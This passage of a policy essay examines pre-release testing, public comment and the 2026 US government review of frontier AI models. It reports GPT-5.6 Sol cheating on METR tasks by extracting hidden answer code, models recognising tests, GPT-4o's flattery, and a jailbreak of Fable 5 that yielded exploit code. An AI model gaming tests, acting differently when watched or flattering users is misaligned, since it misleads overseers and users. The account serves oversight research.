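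Another reason to keep test questions private is that once they are online, developers may train later models on them, whether by accident or on purpose. The test would then no longer be a valid measure of those models.

Companies will be tempted to keep too much secret. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and material that would endanger its computer security, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The same rule would suit a comment period. The FAA keeps comments out of its public file if the sender marks them as confidential business information. With a similar rule for AI models, a rival company or a security firm could safely submit its own evidence.

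The NRC has a way to handle important facts that it cannot publish. Some of NuScale's design documents are too sensitive to release, yet the NRC treats the issues they cover as settled. Participants in certain later hearings can ask to see these documents under controlled conditions. An AI regulator could let a few vetted outsiders read the full file during the waiting period and state publicly whether the summary is fair. Without such an arrangement, even a company under review may struggle to check the regulator's reasoning. One chemical manufacturer complained to GAO that the EPA would not identify the similar substances on which it had based its risk assessment.

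### What readers can judge without the model

A careful reader can find many problems in a system card. Suppose a developer reports that a model gave ten professional biologists no useful help with a dangerous experiment. A biologist could object that professionals need little help and that the developer should have tested beginners. A statistician might add that a test with ten people could detect only a large effect.

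Or suppose that, according to the draft card, the model refused 980 of 1,000 requests for help with chemical weapons. An attacker could still get help by rewording a request many times. If each rewording has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A commenter can do this calculation from the draft card alone and ask the company for the failure rate after 50 attempts.

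Readers can't tell from the document whether the attempts are independent. The 20 failures may all have exploited one quirk that the company has since repaired, or they might have worked every time, and someone has to try the model to find out. Outsiders also need the model itself to learn whether its safeguards hold in Yoruba as well as in English, how it behaves after four hours of conversation with a distressed person, or what it does when another company's software gives it instructions. A system card covers these things only if the developer thought to test them.

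Comments on documents are most useful for finding tests that the developer did badly or left out, but they can't establish that the model would pass the missing tests.

### Staged release and GPT-2

A developer can also learn from outsiders by letting some of them use a model before everyone else. In a limited preview, the developer gives selected people access to the model it plans to release. In a staged release, it starts with a smaller or more restricted version and releases the next one if nothing bad happens.

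OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, citing the risk of deceptive and abusive text. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what outside researchers learned about GPT-2 in the meantime. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists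 could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI released the full version anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The delay also gave others time to catch up. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. People could then get a model of that kind whether or not OpenAI published its own weights. A frontier model today costs far too much for two researchers to copy, though a rival company might have something similar within months. Nine months between the first and last stages would also be very long now, because a developer may replace a model in less time.

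### What users found in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad decisions and angry or paranoid thoughts. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI published an unusually frank account in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users. Afterwards it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to let volunteers try some models and give feedback before release.

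This case is fairly good evidence for wide previews but weak evidence for inviting comments on documents. Ordinary users noticed within days what the company's tests had missed. A draft system card would have contained no result on flattery to dispute, although an alert reader might have asked why there was none. A preview can also mislead. OpenAI in effect asked whether users preferred the new answers, and people often prefer flattery. A preview needs a way for users to report what worries them, and someone at the company or the regulator who will take an expert's vague complaint seriously.

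This was a routine update, which makes it a difficult case for waiting periods. Under every scheme in Tarnbrook's fictional year, a small change in the model's manner went out with no wait. A regulator could hardly demand 30 days for each such update, but it could require the developer to send them to a small share of users first and to keep the old version ready.

### A preview is already a release

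A preview lets outsiders use the model, so a tester may copy dangerous instructions or leak what the model can do, and a rival can collect its answers to train another model. The company can close a tester's account afterward, but it can't recover answers the model has already given.

The state laws' exception for evaluation makes sense for 50 testers who have signed an agreement, but a company that offers a "preview" to two million paying subscribers has released the model. A law with a waiting period would need to limit how many people can use a preview and for what purpose. It could allow previews during the wait only on the company's own servers and only for named users, and require the company to record what they do and be able to cut them off immediately. Previews should not include the model's weights, except under the kind of security that a government laboratory can provide.

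The problems a preview can reveal also depend on who uses it. Security researchers will attack the safeguards, while business customers mostly check whether the product does their work. Neither group is likely to include many teenagers or people in a mental health crisis, and a company shouldn't expose such people to an untested model just to learn what happens. Some harms will appear only after general release, so a preview cannot replace monitoring.

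### Whether to ask the public at all

The people who will be affected by a frontier model now have little say in its release. The viewers in Jackson had a similar complaint, and they knew things about their television station that the FCC had not found out. A teacher or a hospital's IT manager may likewise know about a danger that no AI company has considered. A comment period lets them report it while the company can still make changes.

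Inviting public comment on a single model would give people less say than it appears to. Under a notice system, the regulator may not be making any decision that comments could influence. People who write to a government and then see the model released on schedule, without getting a reply, may well trust the process less than before. Like comment on general standards, comment on a single model is easier to defend as a way to gather facts than as a form of democratic consent.

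Comments also leave a record. If the regulator orders a stay and the developer sues, a court will want to see the evidence for the order, and detailed comments could supply some of it. If the model is released and harms somebody, the record may show that the company had been warned. But every comment the regulator must answer is another possible ground for a lawsuit, as it is in rulemaking. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring answers only to petitions with specific evidence, as the FCC does, and letting officials read the rest without replying.

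Hardly any commenters can test the model, which is the most obvious objection to asking the public about it. The objection would be decisive if comment were meant to replace testing. But a commenter who spots a missing test can help the people who do have access, provided the comment reaches them early enough. The NuScale comments were useful even though no commenter could run a reactor.

Organised campaigns are a more practical worry, since a rival might pay for thousands of objections to cause a delay. The number of objections alone would not cause one if the law fixed the end of the comment period and gave officials no power to extend it because of volume. The FCC has long known that competitors may file objections to be paid to withdraw them, and its rules limit such payments to the objector's legitimate expenses. An AI regulator could copy that rule and require commenters to disclose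 who is paying them.

Advance publication also gives competitors time to hurry out their own models or cut their prices, and criminals time to prepare attacks on the new model. The harm is probably modest for most releases. Developers publish much of the same information on launch day, so a competitor gains only a few weeks, and an attacker can't try anything until the model is available. The danger is greater if the notice reveals that the model can break into a widely used program that nobody has repaired yet. The regulator should then hold back that part of the notice and warn the program's maker first.

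These objections mostly apply to asking the public the general question of whether a model should be released. The FAA's narrower question avoids many of them. The regulator would first settle its general standards through ordinary rulemaking. It would then invite comment on a model only if the release notice disclosed a feature the regulator had not foreseen when it wrote the standards, and only on that feature. If the public had already been able to comment on the same feature in another company's model, the regulator could skip this step.

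Tarnbrook's September tool, which lets its model operate a computer, would qualify if it were the first of its kind. On the first day of the 30-day wait, the regulator publishes a two-page description of the tool, a summary of the test results and a proposed condition that the model must ask the user before it makes a purchase or deletes a file. It allows 14 days for comment. A hospital's computer manager writes that the condition would not cover some older medical software, which changes a patient's record at a single click without deleting anything. The regulator sends the comment to the tool's testers, who have 16 days to try the tool on a copy of the software.

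## The testing period: who tests, with what access and for how long

Tarnbrook's testers had 16 days to examine one new tool. Most outside testers whose testing dates are public have had less time to examine a whole frontier model. They have worked under voluntary agreements, and since the start of 2025 their testing periods have ranged from three working days to about three weeks. A developer licence could set a minimum testing period and specify what testers may see.

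### From handover to retest

The developer first gives testers a version of the model close to the one it plans to release. Testers usually use it through the company's own servers, so the weights stay there. They need the model with its safeguards to see what an ordinary user could get from it. They also need a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, to see what it could do for someone who had got past the safeguards. Contracts, accounts and security checks can take several days, but the company and the testers can settle these before the testing period begins.

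Next, the testers decide which dangers to look for. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary European Union code, lists four that every company signing it must examine: loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company must also look for other serious risks that its model might pose.

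Most of the skilled work goes into elicitation, getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a hacking task at first may succeed with better instructions, more time to think, software tools or extra training. The code requires testers to get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares the practice of eight developers and mentions flexible limits on the length of a model's output in cyber tests. Testers must also check that a low score reflects the model's real ability, because a broken tool or an unexpected refusal can make a capable model look harmless.

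The testers then attack the safeguards, and much of this work can now run automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. About 970 such chips could do this in 30 days, and 10,000 could do it in three.

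Finally, the testers report what they found, the developer fixes the problems, and the testers test the model again. These steps have to happen in order. If the testers report on day 20 of a 30-day period and the developer needs five days to retrain the model, five days remain to check that the fix works and has not damaged something else. If the testers find a serious problem on day 28, there is no time to fix it and retest, so the developer would have to delay the release voluntarily or the regulator would have to order a stay.

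Money helps testers most by letting them repeat tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, ten times through a simulated attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack seven times, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, completed it twice in ten attempts. If the two models were equally able, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Forty attempts by each model, with the same success rates, would leave very little doubt that the difference was real, and with enough computers all the attempts could run at once.

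Other work is harder to speed up. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol spend several days at a time looking for weaknesses in widely used software, and running more of these campaigns in parallel doesn't make each one shorter. Somebody also has to design a new test before a machine can run it. Studies of whether a model helps beginners in a real laboratory need volunteers, bench space and time for cultures to grow. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change that judgement.

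### Government institutes and private testers

The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the present administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

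NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge about weapons that a private tester could not lawfully hold. The announcement gives no minimum length for a test.

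UK AISI also tests models before release by agreement with developers, as do several private groups. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models work on their own. Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio for biological dangers, and the security company Irregular for hacking ability.

The private testers depend on the companies for access. METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff to approve the published text. Both sides informally understood that this review was meant to protect trade secrets, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

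Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with, and that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main contact in government. She would prefer a network of university and non-profit institutes with their own computers and stable funding. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) instead suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for the classified assessments under that year's executive order. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The federation concedes that adding another assessor would take more time.

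A licence could make testers less dependent on the developer without creating a new institution. It could require the developer to give access to any tester the regulator names, and let the tester report to the regulator without the developer's approval. The developer would keep the right to mark trade secrets in the public version of the report.

### What testers can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal numbers and train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them the whole model, including the signals that guide training. At each level, the company can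 disclose more or less about the training data, its own tests and its safeguards.

More access can save testers time. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a question about a virus one time in five. A tester who sees only the answers has to ask about 1,500 times to measure that rate to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If the tester can also see the probability the model assigns to each answer, one request may be enough. Seeing the probabilities helps less with models that reason at length before answering, since each run of reasoning can lead to different probabilities.

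Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Testers can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities, and their records of successful attacks would be useful to criminals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit these risks by giving testers temporary accounts, logging everything they do, or having them work on the company's premises. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for releases with a large jump in ability, and white-box access for the biggest advances or when the release decision depends on the tests.

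They also point out that a company gains little by handing over extensive documentation on its model if testers have only a week, which is too short to use it. A statute that fixes only the number of days could have the opposite fault, because a company could comply by giving testers a month with a heavily filtered version limited to a few hundred requests a day.

### How long tests have taken

Developers and testers have published the length of only some tests. The next table draws on miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled from developers' system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked the results, so individual entries may be wrong.

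| Model and release | Tester | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Most of the work took place in a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier version of the model |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI gives the first figure, METR the second |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First version arrived four weeks before release |
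| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week | An early version, seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Preliminary findings after ten days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI | 8 days and one week | CAISI's week included at least two or three days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 3 working days and one week | Released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 |
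| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. Many system cards mention outside testers without giving dates, so other tests may have been longer or shorter. A tester who receives a model seven days before its release may have much less than seven days to test it, because the company needs the results before launch.

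Testing periods used to be longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and its testers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before that model's release in May 2024. In September 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview. Periods have not shortened steadily since then, as testing of GPT-5 lasted three weeks. UK AISI's time fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, though it may have been able to reuse much of its earlier work.

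### Complaints and replies

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had previously taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. This is a reasonable answer for repeated runs of an existing test, but less so for dangers that testers discover by exploring, as seems to have happened with GPT-4.

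Anthropic acknowledged arranging the outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at "fairly short notice", according to miclchen. For Opus 4.6, Apollo received one version 12 days before release and a second version two days later. Apollo expected that the experiments it wanted would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule. This is probably the clearest public case of a test that failed for lack of time.

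Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They accept that short periods help developers keep to their release dates and limit the time their staff spend helping testers. While the European code was still in draft, some in the industry objected that its demands for time, computing and engineering help went far beyond existing practice.

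### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice offers them a way to show that they have done so. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still carried the July 2025 text. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, xAI has signed the part on safety, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

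The code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Internal and external testers must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. That is four weeks, close to the 30 days in Tarnbrook's example. Most of the tests in the table were much shorter, although several took place before the code existed.

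Samwald and colleagues would let a company skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full process. To show this, the company must find no new kind of danger, no more than a negligible increase in scores on standard tests, and no known difference that would increase the risk. The second is when the company searched early for qualified testers, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that began its search only after finishing the model would need about eight weeks for the call and the tests together.

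The code contains no waiting period. A company must give the EU's AI Office its report on the model by the day the model goes on the market. If the office has received an interim version and thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, so officials may not read the full results until three weeks after the public starts using the model. Only the company's general safety framework is due earlier. The company must settle it at least two weeks before release and hand it over within five business days, so officials should have it at least a week before release.

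### China's filing system

China makes companies wait for officials before launching some AI services. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Technical requirements from February 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so its purpose differs from that of a test for whether a model can help with weapons.

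The interim measures set no time limit for the assessment. Practitioners usually tell companies to allow several months. The administration's public lists show when a service completed its filing but not when it applied, so outsiders can't calculate the average wait. A covered service may not open to the public until its filing is complete, so the system works as a licence for each service.

### Why a longer test buys less than it seems to

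The number of trials limits how rare a failure testers can rule out. If they see no failure in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000. If people hold ten million conversations a day with the model, it could fail 100 times a day. To lower that upper limit to ten failures a day, testers would need three million clean trials. Doubling the testing period at the same pace only halves the limit.

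OpenAI has a testing method it calls deployment simulation. The new model writes a new final reply to past conversations with the previous model, and software counts the bad answers. When OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.5, which was already in use, the simulated rates of bad answers typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. The method can cover many ordinary conversations quickly, but old conversations contain little about uses that people will invent for the new model.

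Testers can also run out of tasks that are hard enough for the model. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. If a model can do work that takes a person a week, a tester given two more weeks with the same tasks would still know little about it.

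Testing GPT-5.6 Sol raised a further difficulty because the model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40). The estimate was 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) when METR excluded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Running the same tasks again would narrow the ranges but would not settle how to count attempts that broke the rules.

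Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being tested for good behaviour in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. In OpenAI's own tests, which differed from Apollo's, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it was being judged slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did. Both sets of tests counted only what the models wrote, and a model could take a test into account without writing about it.

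More time helps little if the model can still recognise the tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo raised this problem about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of the tests. OpenAI's deployment simulation produced hardly any reasoning about being tested, probably because the conversations were real. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. A later model that seemed better behaved might have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that outsiders can't tell which in ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

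Testers may also examine a version of the model that is never released. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer testing period makes this problem worse if developers keep improving the model during the tests. Freezing the model on the day of filing would prevent this, but it would also delay harmless repairs. A more practical rule would let the developer change the model, provided it lists the changes and gives testers a few days with the final version to repeat the tests whose results are most likely to differ. The European code already requires a new assessment before a developer releases a deliberate change that may materially affect the risk.

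Users may also find what the tests missed, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that neither its staff nor outside testers saw.

### What short tests have caught

Even so, outside testers have learned useful things before release. The table shows what four of them reported about GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. None of the reported results include the number of days spent testing.

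| Tester | Access | Main finding | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The final version, a "railfree" version and the model's written reasoning | Detected cheating more often than in any public model METR had tested with the same set-up | No reliable time horizon; OpenAI had to approve the text |
| UK AISI | Early access | Completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts | The test networks were smaller and simpler than real ones |
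| SecureBio | Two pre-release versions and a railfree one, with biological filters off | Record scores on several expert-level biology tests | The model had weaknesses in judgement and in decisions about risk |
| Irregular | The model in Irregular's own software | Solved 19 of 197 challenges that involve unknown flaws in current products | No success at the hardest level; weak against well-defended targets |

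In Irregular's tests, the model found a flaw that let people with read-only rights change and delete data in a widely used database, and another that let one phone app read other apps' private data. This result is useful whatever happens to the release, because software makers can repair such flaws before the model reaches the public if testers warn them in time.

SecureBio found that the version it tested could reliably identify a way to get past a commercial system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The method was already known and is awkward to use, so the finding was not an emergency, but a regulator would still want to know about it before the release.

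These results suggest that a short period is enough for specialists with ready-made tests to measure a model against its predecessor. For a new base model, the European figure of 20 business days is a reasonable minimum, since it leaves some time to adapt the tests and repeat the ones that failed. Extending the period from four weeks to eight would probably add less than extending it from one to four, unless the testers used the extra time to build something new.

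A licence could let some testing continue after release. CAISI's agreements already cover evaluation after a model becomes public, and the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on real use can complement earlier tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. With continued special access, Apollo could have built its experiments on Opus 4.6 in the weeks after release and reported to a regulator with authority over the developer. This would not work if the developer published the model's weights, so testers would have to finish those experiments before release, even if they took longer than a month.

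## The United States' 30-day review of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the United States government ran something close to a testing period for frontier models, though Congress had passed no law to create one. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Within four weeks the government had caused Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. Neither company needed a federal licence to release its models, and nobody sought public comment on either decision.

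### What the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a framework and a classified benchmark of models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would presumably not be covered.

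The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

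Section 3(c) states that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, not when the public does. A developer that gave officials a model on 1 September could share it with partners on 1 October, and the order would not limit how long the partners had it before the public did. The words "up to" also make 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gave officials only three days with a model would be within the order's terms. In Tarnbrook's example, the 30 days were a minimum and ended with the model's release.

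The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials find something dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, and the model details the government collects could attract attackers.

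### From 90 days to 30

A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The president was due to sign that draft on 21 May but cancelled a few hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly counsel to the vice president, called the shorter period in the signed order a minor win for the industry. He added that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become compulsory. The only other notable change added the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations, where the draft had named only the director of NIST, an agency within the Commerce Department.

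Thirty days looks like a political compromise, and the order gives no technical reason for it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the release, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards.

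Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

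The government used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect at once and avoids notice-and-comment rulemaking. The government had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The requirement had no end date and would last until the Commerce Department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

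On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that users got the models back on 1 July. The controls therefore lasted 18 days and the loss of access lasted 19, which is why published accounts differ by a day.

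It is doubtful that the department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet the letter covered nearly all foreigners. The larger problem is that Fable 5's users receive answers but never the model's weights or code, so it isn't clear that anything has been exported. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It could reply that a foreign laboratory might train a copy on the model's answers, but the essay finds that existing rules do not favour this argument.

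Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible, but he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

### Two accounts of the same weekend

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The administration said that officials had made clear Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new order, that Anthropic brushed them off when they raised the jailbreak, and that the company could have avoided the controls by engaging seriously. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export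 controls as a last resort after the company refused.

If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks believed, a sensible procedure would have let officials act without waiting 30 days. The warning came from a competent source with money invested in Anthropic, and the model was already in public use.

Anthropic disputes most of this account. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found them. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much less capable model.

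The jailbreak looks minor on the public evidence. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but the other models were public, so anyone with the report could repeat the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. The administration's account comes from unnamed officials and from Sacks.

The dispute ended when Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the 18 days of controls led to a modest improvement in safeguards that the government's own testers already thought were good.

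Outsiders can't tell how much the administration's dispute with Anthropic, rather than the model itself, influenced the decision. Earlier in the year the administration had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was still fighting that in court. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

### OpenAI waits for approval

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance.

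OpenAI agreed. It had already shown officials the models and its plans, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview "at their request", according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

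*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations got access to the model. Officials approved each customer individually, which The Next Web (2026) describes as going beyond the voluntary review in the order. TechSpot reports that the administration believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. This is a better argument than the one for suspending Fable 5, because a delay before launch gives defenders a head start without taking a product away from people who already rely on it.

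Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" on 7 July, and the public got the models on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman told CNBC of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes. Outsiders would need to know what those changes were to judge whether the wait had made the models safer.

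All 13 days fell in the stage for which the order sets no time limit. The order's 30-day limit, had it applied, would have covered only the time before the partners got the model on 26 June. A statute that copied the order's wording could therefore set a 30-day limit on review and still let officials keep a model from the public for months.

In practice, GPT-5.6 came close to needing a model licence. OpenAI had received only a request and could legally have refused, but refusing would have looked risky two weeks after the suspension of Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

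| | The order's text | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Export control letter | Request |
| What the government limited | Nothing, since access is voluntary | A model already on sale | The public launch |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | None | None announced |
| Time taken | – | 18 days of controls | 13 days from preview to public release |
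| Who could use the model meanwhile | The government | At first nobody; listed partners could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 approved organisations |
| How it ended | Not specified | New classifier, then a decision to lift the controls | Official approval |

### The unpublished framework

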